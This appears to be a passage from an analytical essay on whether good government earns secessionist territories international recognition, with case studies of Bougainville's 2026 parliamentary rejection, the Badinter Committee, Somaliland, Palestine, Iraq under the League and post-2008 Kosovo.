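Under the weapons plan, former fighters put their guns in containers with two locks, and the UN observer mission held one of the keys. In May 2005 the mission declared the plan complete, although one armed group, the Me'ekamui, had not joined it. Eight years later, a UN report that appears in the Autonomous Bougainville Government's *weapons disposal* found a general "lack of awareness" that disarmament had anything to do with the referendum. If people did not know about the condition, it could not have given them a reason to hand in their guns.

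Voting began on 23 November 2019. The Japan Times' *Bougainville people vote to create world's newest nation* (2019) gives the result as 176,928 votes for independence and 3,043 for greater autonomy. Turnout was about 85 per cent.

### The vote of December 2026

The two governments then spent almost seven years consulting on the result and arguing about how parliament should vote on it. In 2023 Ezekiel Massatt, the Bougainville minister responsible for independence, complained that Papua New Guinea had abandoned an agreed simple majority for a higher one. In the *Melanesian Agreement* of June 2025, Papua New Guinea recognised independence as the "legitimate choice" of Bougainville's people. In return, Bougainville agreed to accept parliament's decision "in the first instance". The speakers of both legislatures were to jointly recommend the voting procedure.

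On 9 June 2026, the national parliament adopted a procedure that required a three-quarters majority. Researchers at the University of Tartu said this surprised many observers. Bougainville's president, Ishmael Toroama, a former rebel commander, said that parliament had acted without the consent of Bougainville's speaker and had broken the agreement (PINA, 2026).

Parliament rejected the referendum result on 2 December 2026 by 81 votes to 25. Ratification needed 89 of the 118 members, according to the rule described in Islands Business' *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville independence vote* (2026). Toroama's complaint about the procedure may well be justified, but the motion would also have failed under a simple majority.

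Few people had expected a different result. Hürriyet Daily News' *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region* (2026) attributes the rejection to fears of encouraging other restive regions and of losing Bougainville's minerals. The first fear is reasonable, because Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages and a short history as a single country. Neither fear concerns how Bougainville's leaders had governed.

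The prime minister, James Marape, told Bougainville that the no vote was "a vote of love" and proposed fifteen more years of self-government, followed by another vote in parliament. He also wants economic independence to come before political independence, according to Infobae's *Aunque obtuvo más del 97% en un plebiscito, Papúa Nueva Guinea rechaza* (2026). This is close to "standards before status", with the parent state judging whether the standards are met. His targets would have Bougainville fund 25 per cent of its budget by 2031, 50 per cent by 2036 and 75 per cent by 2041, according to Sözcü's *Halkın yüzde 97'si ülke kurmak için referandumda 'evet' demişti*. In June he had also asked for lasting peace and an end to armed factions, as RNZ Pacific's *PNG’s ruling party supports 15-year transition period for Bougainville* (2026) reported.

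These targets are at least clear, and a new state that cannot pay its teachers will soon be in trouble. But Joku reports in *Bougainville Independence From PNG Could Change Geopolitical Landscape* that Bougainville raises only 5.5 per cent of its 2026 budget itself. To reach 75 per cent, it would probably have to reopen Panguna, the mine that helped start the war, and some residents oppose this.

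Papua New Guinea also has some control over whether Bougainville meets its targets. In RNZ Pacific's *Bougainville minister angry over change in vote on independence* (2023), Massatt estimated that the national government owed Bougainville about a billion kina in guaranteed grants. The national minister for Bougainville affairs, Manaseh Makiba, had claimed that Bougainville received more funding than any other province. Even if Bougainville met every target, it would get only another vote in parliament, where members would have the same reasons to refuse.

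Bougainville's leaders have their own timetable, which they have already changed once. In June 2025 they wanted full independence by September 2027, according to RNZ's *'Melanesian relationship agreement' endorsed at Bougainville independence talks* (2025), and some news reports still give that date. *Bougainville presses for self-government by 2027, independence by 2030* (Tawanakoro, 2026) describes a later plan, in which Bougainville takes on further powers of self-government on 1 September 2027 and becomes independent in 2030. After the December vote, Toroama called for calm and promised to continue within the existing legal framework, according to PINA's *President Toroama vows to pursue Bougainvillle independence after PNG Parliament vote* (2026).

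He could still declare independence without consent, but Henry Ivarature, an academic at the Pacific Security College in Canberra, told the news agency AFP that he doubts other states would recognise it (*Bougainville fustige le refus par la Papouasie-Nouvelle-Guinée de lui accorder l'indépendance*, Boursorama, 2026).

Sceptics can fairly point out that Bougainville's leaders accepted parliament's final say in 2001 and again in 2025, and that nobody had promised them a particular result. But the refusal is a problem for the argument that respect for borders prevents wars. Bougainville's leaders put away most of their weapons, waited for their referendum and won it overwhelmingly, whereas Kosovo became independent after a guerrilla war and a NATO bombing campaign. If a peaceful process ends in refusal, the next separatist movement may conclude that violence works better.

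### When the parent state has abused its people

The consent rule is hardest to defend when the parent state has attacked the people whose territory it wants to keep. Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo in 1999. Papua New Guinea blockaded Bougainville during the war, and many people died for lack of medicine. Defenders of remedial secession argue that a state holds territory on behalf of the people who live there, so a government that expels or starves them has no right to veto their secession.

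This reply shows that consent is not always necessary. But somebody has to decide whether the abuse was grave enough, and the Security Council, which has the most authority to do so, often cannot agree. The exception could also give an armed group a reason to provoke reprisals, in the hope of foreign support.

Abusive governments can also fall. Serbs overthrew Milošević in October 2000, and by 2006 a democratic government in Belgrade was offering Kosovo wide autonomy. Serbia asked why it should lose a province for the crimes of a regime that its own people had removed. Ahtisaari was probably right that Kosovo's Albanians would not peacefully accept Serbian rule again, but that judgement is more about keeping the peace than about who deserved the territory.

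Papua New Guinea can make a better case than Serbia could. It ended the war by agreement, gave Bougainville autonomy and allowed a referendum on independence. Whether this makes up for the abuse depends partly on whether the referendum gave voters a real choice.

The Supreme Court of Canada suggested a middle course in its 1998 opinion on Quebec. It found that Quebec had no right to leave unilaterally, but that a clear vote for independence would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate in good faith. It added that other states might take a refusal to negotiate into account when deciding whether to recognise Quebec. The court based this duty on Canada's constitution, so it does not bind Papua New Guinea, but the idea would work well elsewhere. A parent state could refuse independence, but could not keep refusing without serious talks. Marape can argue that fifteen more years of consultation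 would satisfy such a duty. Massatt, now Bougainville's vice-president, has replied that there is "no appetite" for new discussions.

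## Do states reward good government with recognition?

Papua New Guinea had obvious reasons to refuse Bougainville, since a parent state loses land, people and revenue when a territory leaves. Other governments lose much less, and they make most of the decisions about recognition. If good government earns recognition at all, these other governments should be the most likely to grant it.

Good government could help a territory win recognition in three ways. It might be sufficient, so that a territory that governs well enough wins recognition. It might be necessary, so that states refuse to recognize a territory that governs badly. Or it might only make recognition easier for a foreign government that already wants to grant it for other reasons, by giving ministers a respectable answer to their critics. Diplomats who told Kosovo's leaders that they had to "earn" their objective implied that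 good government would be sufficient.

### Europe's test for the Yugoslav republics

The European Community once came close to formally examining candidates for recognition. On 16 December 1991 it issued guidelines on recognising new states, and a second declaration that told the six Yugoslav republics how to apply and gave them a week to do so. The Badinter Committee would then advise on each application, and the Community's governments would decide by 15 January. Rich (1993), then an Australian diplomat, calls this procedure "virtually unprecedented" in *Recognition of States*. He also notes that the guidelines made recognition subject to "the political realities in each case", which governments rarely admit so openly.

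The Yugoslav republics faced extra requirements. They had to accept a draft peace convention, including its chapter on human rights and minorities. They also had to guarantee that they had no claims on a neighbouring Community member's territory and would not use a name that implied such a claim. This guarantee was meant for Macedonia, which shares its name with a region in northern Greece.

Serbia and Montenegro declined to apply, arguing that the great powers had recognised them as states in 1878. The Committee gave its opinions on the other four on 11 January 1992.

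| Republic | The Committee's opinion | The Community's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Met the conditions | Recognised it on 15 January |
| Macedonia | Met the conditions; its name implied no territorial claim | Withheld recognition because of the name |
| Croatia | Met the conditions, except that its law on minorities was incomplete | Recognised it on 15 January |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Had not shown, by a referendum, that its peoples wanted independence | Recognised it on 7 April, after a referendum |

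Croatia fell short on legal protection for its Serbs. The draft convention required a "special status" for some minority areas, with substantial control over local government, policing, courts and schools, and Croatia's constitutional law left out part of this. Croatia's president wrote to Badinter accepting the missing provisions in principle, and the Community recognised Croatia four days after the Committee published its opinion. Croatia amended the law in May. In its *Observations on Croatian Constitutional Law* of July 1992, the Committee found that the new version satisfied general international law but still fell short in places of what Croatia had accepted. By then Croatia had a seat at the United Nations, though it did not control about a third of its territory.

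Macedonia had done more to satisfy the examiners. It controlled its territory and was at peace, and on 6 January its assembly had amended the constitution to renounce any claim on its neighbours. But the Community's members wanted to act together, which in practice gave Greece a veto. In June they said they would recognise the republic only "under a name which does not include the term Macedonia". The United Nations admitted it in April 1993 under a provisional description, and several of the Community's largest members recognised it that December. The dispute with Greece lasted until 2018, when the country agreed to change its name to North Macedonia.

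Macedonia's case is some of the best evidence that good conduct is not enough to win recognition. The governments that set the test also chose the examiners, then disregarded their finding that Macedonia had passed. Still, recognition was only delayed, and few territories have a neighbour that objects to their name.

The test was also a poor measure of how anyone governed. The Committee had less than three weeks, and examined constitutions, laws and written undertakings. The Community likewise recognised eight former Soviet republics on 31 December 1991 because they had given assurances that they would meet the guidelines. It recognised Tajikistan on the same basis two weeks later, and by the summer Tajikistan was in a civil war.

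Bosnia's case counts against the idea that good government is necessary for recognition. In its referendum at the end of February 1992, turnout was 63.4 per cent and more than 99 per cent of voters chose independence, but most Serbs, about 31 per cent of the population, boycotted the vote. Bosnia's government could not keep order when the Community and the United States recognised the country. A few weeks later the Yugoslav army kidnapped Bosnia's president at Sarajevo airport, and Rich remarks that anyone who read a newspaper knew that the country could hardly be described as a state. The United Nations still admitted it on 22 May.

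Western governments recognized Bosnia because it was in danger and they wanted to stop a war. They believed that recognition, together with UN peacekeepers, had calmed the fighting in Croatia, and they hoped it would do the same in Bosnia. Caplan's *Europe and the Recognition of New States in Yugoslavia* describes how the prospect of recognition had earlier served a similar purpose, on the argument that it might deter the authorities in Belgrade. The war in Bosnia went on until 1995 and killed about 100,000 people.

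The United States instead made good conduct a condition of diplomatic relations, which a government can grant slowly and withdraw easily, rather than of recognition. On 25 December 1991 it recognised all the former Soviet republics outside the Baltic, including Georgia, which had no functioning government. But it opened diplomatic relations at once with only some of them. Six others had to wait until they made commitments to responsible security policies and democratic principles.

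When nobody disputes that a new state exists, other governments seldom ask how it is run. The international lawyer Vidmar found in his doctoral thesis on new states after the Cold War that, in such cases, all other states normally granted recognition without an enquiry. They accepted Eritrea once Ethiopia had agreed, though Eritrea has never held a national election. Even the few constitutions that give a region a clear right to leave tend not to test how well it is governed. Coggins (2017) observes in *How Do States Respond to Secession?* that the law in those countries sets a high standard of popular support.

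### Somaliland's thirty-four years

Somaliland had governed itself for more than three decades before any member of the United Nations recognised it. The former British protectorate became independent on 26 June 1960 and five days later united with the former Italian colony to its south to form Somalia. In 1988 the forces of Somalia's dictator, Mohamed Siad Barre, bombed Somaliland's main city, Hargeisa, and killed tens of thousands of people from the Isaaq clan. After his regime collapsed in 1991, the rebels who had fought him in the north declared Somaliland independent again.

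Somaliland's leaders made peace largely on their own. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) attributes the peace to traditional leaders, negotiated consensus and reconciliation among local communities, and calls it Somaliland's strongest argument for legitimacy. Kosovo, by contrast, had a UN mission to build its institutions and NATO troops to protect them. Somaliland's clans fought one another again in the mid-1990s, but by 2001 its people could vote on a constitution. In 2003 the president won re-election by 80 votes on the first official count, and his opponent eventually accepted the result. Opposition candidates defeated sitting presidents in 2010 and 2024, and both times the loser left office peacefully. Nothing comparable has happened in Ethiopia, Eritrea or Djibouti.

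The record has serious defects. Voters elected the lower house to a five-year term in 2005, but it sat until 2021. Members of the upper house, the Guurti, have never faced a popular vote, yet they have repeatedly extended their own terms and those of other politicians. The 2024 presidential election was two years late. The authorities have arrested journalists, and no woman won a seat in the lower house in 2021.

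The events in Las Anod were worse. Many people in this eastern town belong to the Dhulbahante clan and never accepted the separation from Somalia. In December 2022 Somaliland's security forces shot at protesters there. War broke out in February 2023, after clan leaders announced that they wanted to be governed from Mogadishu, the Somali capital. Somaliland's army shelled the town. Amnesty International reported more than 100 deaths in the first months, and the United Nations estimated that well over 150,000 people had fled. Local fighters drove the army out in August, and Somalia has since made the area one of its federal states. Somaliland's leaders justify their secession partly by what Siad Barre did to Hargeisa, so the shelling especially damaged their case.

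But these defects do not explain the decades without recognition. In 2010 Las Anod was quiet and Somaliland had just completed a peaceful change of government, yet no state recognised it. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations through most of the 1990s without a central government. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries for political rights and civil liberties, has for years rated Somaliland "partly free" and Somalia "not free".

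Somaliland also had an unusually good answer to the African Union's worry about borders, because it claims the frontiers that Britain left in 1960. An African Union mission that visited in 2005 called Somaliland's case "unique and self-justified" and recommended that the Union find a special way to deal with the case. The Union continued to support Somalia's unity, and Western governments generally replied that African states should recognise Somaliland first. If a good record were enough, Somaliland should have won recognition around this time.

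Somaliland's first serious offer of recognition came from Ethiopia, a landlocked country that wanted a coast. The two signed a memorandum on 1 January 2024, under which Ethiopia would reportedly lease 19 kilometres of shoreline on the Gulf of Aden and recognise Somaliland at a later date. Somalia protested, Turkey mediated, and by the end of the year Ethiopia had settled with Somalia instead.

### Why Israel recognised it

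Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025. Its ambassador, Michael Lotem, later said the decision acknowledged what Somalilanders had built over 35 years, according to Africanews' *Israel’s first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026). Earned sovereignty would predict this explanation.

Somaliland's location suggests another reason for Israel to recognize it. Somaliland lies across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, where the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports, have launched attacks on Israel. JNS's *Israeli envoy becomes world’s first ambassador to Somaliland* (2026) reports that Somaliland's president, Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, expected security cooperation with Israel to begin by the end of 2026 and left open the possibility of an Israeli military presence. Somalia's president, who is not a neutral source, has accused Israel of wanting a naval base. Abdullahi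 said in the autumn of 2026 that no talks on a base had taken place. He described water as his priority, and Israel had trained fifty of Somaliland's water engineers.

The timing favours the strategic explanation. Somaliland's democracy was about as good in 2010 as in 2025, so its quality cannot easily explain why Israel recognised it when it did, but the Houthis began firing at Israel in October 2023. Israel's decision also came only three weeks after Somaliland's security forces fired on demonstrators in the western town of Borama, reportedly killing at least 19 people. A government mainly rewarding good conduct would probably have waited for an investigation.

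Good government may still have helped. *The world ignored Somaliland for 35 years. Israel didn't* (Ayoub, 2026), an opinion article for an Israeli news site, argues that a "stable, Israel-friendly partner" on that coast is an important security asset. The argument depends on stability, because a government that cannot control its own port or keep an agreement after an election is not much use as an ally, even in a good location.

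Somalia, the African Union, the Arab League and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation all criticised Israel's decision. Taiwan's foreign ministry welcomed it and called Israel and Somaliland "like-minded democratic partners" (The Rio Times, *Somali Leader Calls Israel, Taiwan Threats*, 2026). Taiwan has had an office in Hargeisa since 2020, but few states recognise Taiwan itself. China, which claims Taiwan, supports Somalia's territorial integrity.

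In early November 2026 Africanews reported that no other UN member had followed Israel in recognising Somaliland, and none appears to have done so by December. Mohamed Hagi, Somaliland's ambassador to Israel, hopes Washington will change its position. In an interview summarised by Wattan News Agency, he predicts that other countries would follow an American recognition, as they did with Kosovo. Later in November, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of American recognition before 2027 at about 3 per cent. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the last trades implied a 49 per cent chance by January 2029, when Donald Trump's term ends. These prices are rough guesses, but traders were evidently betting on Trump's plans, since nobody expected Somaliland's government to improve that much in two years.

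Even Israel's recognition of Somaliland may be insecure. Israelis voted on 27 October 2026, and *Israel Vote Clouds Somaliland Recognition* (Ncube, 2026) relays Israeli media reports that Somaliland feared a new government might drop the recognition, although unnamed Israeli figures insisted that it would not. If Somaliland had earned recognition through its 35 years of work, it would have little reason to worry about an Israeli election.

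Somaliland has obtained other benefits without recognition. DP World, a port operator from Dubai, has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the port of Berbera. In November 2026 Abdullahi spent 17 days in the United Arab Emirates, which does not recognise his state, while Somalia was expelling the Emirati ambassador over port deals and other alleged interference (*Somaliland President Home From UAE Amid Row*, The Rio Times, 2026). Investors need a working harbour and a government that can guarantee their contracts, and Somaliland could offer both. Good government does seem to have helped Somaliland earn these benefits, though Berbera's position on a major shipping route must have helped too.

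### The Palestinian Authority in 2011 and 2025

The Palestinian case allows a comparison of one territory at two dates. The Palestinian Authority, which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization created in the 1990s, runs parts of the West Bank under Israeli occupation. In August 2009 its prime minister, Salam Fayyad, a former International Monetary Fund official, published a plan to build the institutions of a state within two years, without waiting for the occupation to end. He hoped that other governments, faced with a working state, would find it hard to deny that it was one.

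He succeeded by the standards of foreign experts. In April 2011 the World Bank, the IMF and the office of the UN's Middle East envoy reported to donors in Brussels. The IMF judged the Authority able to run the economic policies expected of a well-functioning state. The UN found that the Authority's government functions were now sufficient for a state in the six areas it examined, which included health, education, infrastructure and the rule of law. The Authority had also cut the foreign aid it needed for running costs from about $1.8 billion in 2008 to less than $1.2 billion in 2010. These reports were much better than any Kosovo received on its eight standards.

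The experts also warned that growth could not last while Israel restricted trade, movement and the use of land. The Authority had lost Gaza to Hamas in 2007, and it governed without a current mandate because its last parliamentary election had been in 2006. Buchanan and the UN in Kosovo both had more in mind than competently run ministries.

President Mahmoud Abbas applied for UN membership that September. In the Security Council's committee on new members, supporters cited the findings of the World Bank and the IMF, while others objected that Hamas controlled Gaza and questioned whether the applicant was peace-loving. The committee reported in November that it could not agree. The United States had already promised a veto. President Barack Obama had told the General Assembly that peace would come from negotiations with Israel and not from UN resolutions, an objection that improving Palestinian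 ministries could not have answered.

A year later the General Assembly made Palestine a non-member observer state by 138 votes to 9, with 41 abstentions. The favourable reports may have made it easier for hesitant governments to vote yes. But many of the 138 had recognised Palestine long before there was anything to assess. About eighty states did so within weeks of November 1988, when the exiled Palestine Liberation Organization declared independence in Algiers without governing any of the territory it claimed.

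The next large group of Western governments recognised Palestine in September 2025. Britain, Canada, Australia and Portugal did so on the 21st, and France and several smaller European states followed over the next few days. By then the Authority was in much worse condition. Fayyad had resigned in 2013, Abbas was still president more than twenty years after being elected to a four-year term, and the Authority could not pay its employees in full, largely because Israel was withholding its tax revenue.

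These governments did ask for reforms. In a June 2025 letter to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, Abbas promised elections within a year and condemned the Hamas attack of October 2023. He also said that a Palestinian state would be demilitarised. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, linked recognition to a promise to hold elections in 2026 without Hamas. Australia, much like the United States in 1991, recognised the state at once but made embassies and full diplomatic relations depend on progress with the reforms.

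Britain made its recognition of Palestine depend mainly on Israel's conduct. In July the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that Britain would recognise Palestine unless Israel agreed to a ceasefire, allowed the UN to resume aid to Gaza and ruled out annexing the West Bank. If Israel had complied, Palestinians would have gone without British recognition because of another government's good behaviour.

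The Palestinian Authority received its best marks for governance in 2011 but most of its Western recognitions in 2025, after two years of war in Gaza had changed public opinion and convinced ministers that a Palestinian state might soon be impossible. The promised reforms made recognition easier to defend politically. Carney and Macron could answer critics who accused them of rewarding Hamas by saying that they were supporting its rival and had obtained commitments from it. But they accepted promises from a leader who had called off an election as recently as 2021, which suggests that they did not need much reassurance.

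### Powerful friends

Three cases could all be exceptions, but Bridget Coggins, an American political scientist, has looked for a pattern in a much larger number. In *Friends in High Places* (2011), she criticizes existing theories for explaining new states only by what happened inside them, although joining the international system also depends on acceptance by its members. She developed the argument in a book, *Power Politics and State Formation in the Twentieth Century* (2014), contrasting it with the usual view that movements succeed when they gain authority and control on the ground.

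Coggins compiled a dataset of well over 200 independence movements that existed between 1931 and 2000, and used statistical models to examine why the great powers recognised some and not others. She then studied particular movements in Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. In her account, great powers consider their own interests, so they are more willing to recognise a movement when they are in conflict with its parent state, and less willing when they have separatists of their own. They also watch one another, because recognising a new state alone is much riskier than recognising it together. She argues that their support explains which movements become states better than control of territory does.

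This fits the three cases well. Germany's early support helped Croatia, Macedonia had a determined opponent inside the Community, and the United States blocked Palestine at the United Nations. But Coggins compared outside support with control of territory, and a movement can control territory while governing it badly. Her results therefore count against the view that states simply acknowledge facts, but only indirectly against the view that they reward good government.

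Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because great powers may prefer to support movements that already look likely to succeed, and some look that way because they are well organised. The rules have changed too. Much of her period was the age of decolonisation, when colonies had a recognised right to independence that regions of existing states lacked. E-IR's *The State of Secession in International Politics* describes the norms on recognition as "somewhat fluid and evolving", so a pattern from the twentieth century may not hold now.

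Russia's recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, is a small test of the same idea. Abkhazia had a lively politics of its own. In 2004 its voters rejected Moscow's preferred presidential candidate, and after a crisis their choice took office. South Ossetia was much smaller and depended on Russia for almost everything, including some of its senior officials. Russia recognised both on the same day in August 2008, soon after its war with Georgia. Whatever its leaders had achieved, Abkhazia gained recognition no earlier than South Ossetia and from hardly any more states.

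### Democracy as a strategy

In *Unrecognized States* (2012) and related articles, Nina Caspersen, a political scientist at the University of York, describes how the leaders of these territories changed their arguments for recognition. In the 1990s they mostly appealed to self-determination and to what the parent state had done to them. After the United Nations set its standards for Kosovo, they increasingly claimed to have earned recognition by building effective and democratic states, and compared these favourably with the states they had left. Leaders in Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh and Somaliland all made this argument.

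Caspersen finds some truth in the claim. Some of these territories held competitive elections, partly to impress foreigners and partly because leaders without recognition needed support at home. But fear of war also encouraged leaders to demand unity and treat opponents as traitors, and many territories depended on a patron state with little interest in their democracy. Expulsions could also shape the electorate. Abkhazia held its elections after most of its Georgians, once the largest group there, had fled in the war of 1992 and 1993. A vote could therefore be fair to the candidates even though a great injustice had determined who was there to take part.

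The strategy has brought very little recognition. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan that broke away as the Soviet Union collapsed, held a presidential election in 2012 in which the opposition candidate won about a third of the vote. Azerbaijan's presidential elections were far less competitive. Yet no UN member ever recognised Nagorno-Karabakh, not even Armenia, its patron. In September 2023 Azerbaijan retook the region in a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

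Caspersen's work also shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. If leaders improve their government because they lack recognition, many unrecognised territories will be better governed than expected. Someone comparing them with recognised states might wrongly conclude that good government does not help territories win recognition, when the lack of recognition came first and prompted the improvement. A study could avoid this mistake by following similar territories over time to see whether those that improved won recognition sooner than those that did not. However, there are probably too few de facto states, and they differ too much, for such a study to be conclusive.

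The choice of cases is also a problem. Macedonia and Somaliland are well known because their treatment looks unfair. Slovenia governed itself competently, passed the Community's test and won recognition four days later, and nobody writes about it as a puzzle. Its recognition could be a success for earned sovereignty, but German support could explain it equally well. Slovenia had both advantages, so its case cannot separate their effects.

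Macedonia had to wait for recognition even after it met the conditions, so meeting them is not sufficient. Bosnia, Eritrea and Kosovo show that governing well is not necessary either. Kosovo won recognition from dozens of states without fully meeting any of its eight standards. It is harder to test whether good government makes recognition easier, because ministers give respectable reasons for their decisions whether or not those reasons moved them. The most useful evidence would be records of governments that wanted to recognise a territory but held back because it was badly run, and such decisions seldom become public.

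If the idea is right, good government helps a territory win recognition only when a powerful state already has another reason to act, and the territory's leaders have little influence over that. For example, Somaliland's politicians did not cause the Houthis to fire missiles at Israel. But if Somaliland had been as violent in 2025 as Somalia was in the 1990s, Israel would have had much less to gain from recognising it.

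## Do conditions change conduct, and does the change last?

Even if governments reliably recognised territories that governed well, earned sovereignty would work only if the prospect of recognition changed how a territory's leaders behaved, and if they kept behaving that way after they were recognised.

### What a promise has to be worth

A vague promise of recognition achieves little, as a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates. Let V be the value of recognition to a territory's government, C the value of what it would give up to meet the conditions, and p the chance that meeting them brings recognition. A government that weighs only these factors will comply if p × V is greater than C. If V is 100 and C is 30, p must be above 0.3. Leaders who put p at 0.2 will not comply, even though recognition is worth more than three times what they would give up.

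This assumes that a government that ignores the conditions has no chance of recognition. If it has some chance anyway, its incentive to comply depends on how much compliance adds to that chance. Suppose leaders put their chances at 90 per cent if they comply and 80 per cent if they don't. Compliance then gains them only 10, less than the 30 they lose by complying, so they will not bother. Kosovo's leaders may have had each of these reasons for not complying at different times. In 2004 Eide found that hardly anyone believed in the UN's offer, but by early 2006 independence looked likely whether or not Kosovo met the standards.

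The losses also fall on particular people. In *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, a book about governments that let foreigners exercise some of their powers, John Ciorciari uses the term "adoption costs" for what leaders may lose under the rule of law, including their wealth and their hold on office. A minister who has to create honest courts risks going to prison, even if the population as a whole gains from them.

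### What a pass reveals

Foreign governments also want to know what kind of leaders they are about to recognise. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that half of all candidates are sincere and would govern well after recognition too. The other half are opportunists, who will stop governing well once it no longer benefits them. If sincere candidates pass the test 90 per cent of the time and opportunists 20 per cent, then out of 100 candidates of each kind, 90 sincere ones and 20 opportunists pass. A candidate that passes therefore has a 90 in 110, or 82 per cent, chance of being sincere.

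If the prize is so attractive that opportunists work hard for it and pass 80 per cent of the time, the same test lets through 90 of 100 sincere candidates and 80 of 100 opportunists. The probability that a candidate who passes is sincere then drops to 53 per cent, hardly better than the 50 per cent the examiners started with. A larger prize therefore makes passing weaker evidence of sincerity, and people who test AI systems have a version of this problem. Supporters of earned sovereignty are in an awkward position, because they need a large prize to make leaders comply at all.

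They can reply that opportunists who pass have at least protected minorities while they were being assessed, which is worth having. Examiners can also choose conditions that are much harder for opportunists to accept than for sincere leaders. Both can put up bilingual road signs about equally easily, but letting an independent prosecutor investigate the prime minister carries little risk only if the prime minister has little to hide. Conduct from before anyone offered a reward is also more revealing. This favours Somaliland's clans, who made peace in the 1990s when no foreign government had promised them anything for it.

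### The commitment problem

Governments rarely withdraw recognition, so they lose much of their leverage when they grant it. A territory's leaders may honestly promise to protect minorities after independence, but they cannot bind themselves or their successors to do it, and foreign governments cannot credibly threaten to take recognition back. Economists call this a commitment problem. It also weakens compliance before recognition. Cautious governments will put off the decision because they expect to lose their leverage, and leaders who think recognition is getting further away have less reason to comply.

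Good conduct may still survive. Some leaders are sincere, some rules are hard to repeal, and voters may get used to fair elections and punish anyone who interferes with them. Foreign governments also have smaller rewards left to offer, such as aid, troops and membership of international organisations. To judge whether this is enough, we have to look at what happened to particular states.

### Iraq's promises to the League of Nations

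Britain governed Iraq after the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations, and by the end of the 1920s it wanted to leave. In 1931 the League's Permanent Mandates Commission drew up conditions for ending a mandate. A territory needed a working administration, enough revenue, the ability to keep order and defend itself, and courts that treated everyone equally. It also had to guarantee minority rights. The list closely resembles the one the UN wrote for Kosovo seventy years later.

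Members of the Commission worried about the Assyrians, a Christian minority, many of whom had served in British-led forces. The British High Commissioner, Francis Humphrys, assured the members that Britain would accept moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of their confidence. Iraq made a formal declaration on minority rights in May 1932 and joined the League in October.

In August 1933, after a clash with armed Assyrians near the Syrian border, the Iraqi army killed unarmed Assyrians in villages across the north. Soldiers shot about 300 people in the village of Simele alone. Estimates of the total killed range from about 600 to 3,000. Crowds cheered the general in command, Bakr Sidqi, when he returned, and he was promoted. The League spent several years looking for another place for the Assyrians to live and settled several thousand of them in Syria. Iraq remained a member of the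 League.

The League had little leverage left by then, but admission may not have been what made Iraq's conduct worse. The Commission had relied heavily on the word of Britain, which wanted to cut its costs and had already secured the use of air bases by treaty. A more sceptical examiner might have found the same hostility to the Assyrians in 1931. If so, Iraq is an example of an uninformative test as much as of a government dropping its promise.

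### Timor-Leste and South Sudan

East Timor became independent in May 2002 as Timor-Leste. A crisis began in 2006 when the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, more than a third of the army, who had complained of discrimination against people from the west of the country. Soldiers, police and gangs fought in the capital, killing at least 37 people, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. Ciorciari describes how the government invited UN police to return with authority to help restore order.

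The government does not seem to have stopped trying once it gained independence. The conditions for independence had been mostly procedural, and none tested whether the new army and police would obey the same orders. The UN had helped set up both forces within about two years. The country also recovered. Power has since changed hands several times through elections, and the UN closed its mission at the end of 2012. An early failure after recognition is therefore weaker evidence of a government's intentions than it may seem at the time.

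South Sudan became independent in July 2011. By December 2013 it was in a civil war between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir and those of his former deputy, Riek Machar. The war is a weak test of conditions, though critics of early independence often cite it. The south's referendum never depended on how it governed, so nobody can tell from this case whether its leaders would have kept governing well after meeting such a condition. A foreign government could reasonably decide to examine a territory's armed factions more closely before recognising it, though postponing the south's referendum might well have restarted the war with Khartoum.

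### Kosovo's record since 2008

Kosovo is a better test, since its leaders had standards to meet before independence and accepted further obligations when they declared it. Radeljić (2014), in *Las discrepancias oficiales*, says the policy changed from "standards before status" to status without standards. That is too harsh a description of Ahtisaari's plan, which put many of the standards into law, but it fits the governments that recognised Kosovo within days, before anyone could know whether Kosovo would carry out the plan.

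The indicators are mixed. Transparency International scores countries out of 100 on how corrupt experts and business people think they are, with higher scores meaning less perceived corruption. Kosovo's score rose from 34 in 2012 to 44 in 2024, while Serbia's fell from 39 to 35. Kosovo's elections are competitive, and governments that lose them leave office.

The courts have done much worse. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes an annual report on each country that hopes to join. In its 2026 report on Kosovo, summarised in Albeu's *EU report*, the Commission found no progress in the judiciary and said that political and economic interests had in some respects gained influence over it. Convictions had risen for ordinary corruption but fallen for high-level corruption. The Kosovo Law Institute, a research group, notes in Albeu's *KLI* that the Commission had found at least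 limited progress in the courts in each of the three previous years. Liza Gashi, a member of Kosovo's parliament, reads the report more favourably in Albeu's *Gashi*, as showing that reform has slowed but not reversed. Both may be right, but UNMIK first set this standard in 2002, and the progress is disappointing nearly two decades after independence.

Part of the explanation is that Kosovo hardly had a government. It held three parliamentary elections in sixteen months, and for most of the period the Commission covered, the parliament had not constituted itself, according to the EU's ambassador in Albeu's *Schuebel*. Turnout fell to 37 per cent in June 2026. During the deadlock Kosovo was forgoing up to €882 million from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, a sum reported in The Brussels Times' *Kosovo urged to accelerate reforms as EU offers €882 million boost* (2026). To receive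 the money, its parliament first had to ratify two agreements. Neither won enough votes at first, and the parliament did not pass them until 13 February 2026, according to *Reform Agenda Update Kosovo March 2026* (2026) by GLPS, a think tank in Pristina. By Gashi's account, Kosovo was the last in the region to do so. The calculation with p, V and C treats a government as one person weighing costs and benefits, but rival parties that cannot agree on a speaker may fail to secure the money even when they all want it.

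Some changes that foreign governments asked for have lasted. Minorities still hold their guaranteed seats in parliament, and nobody can amend the constitution without the votes of two-thirds of the members in those seats. This protection has probably survived because it does not depend on the majority's goodwill.

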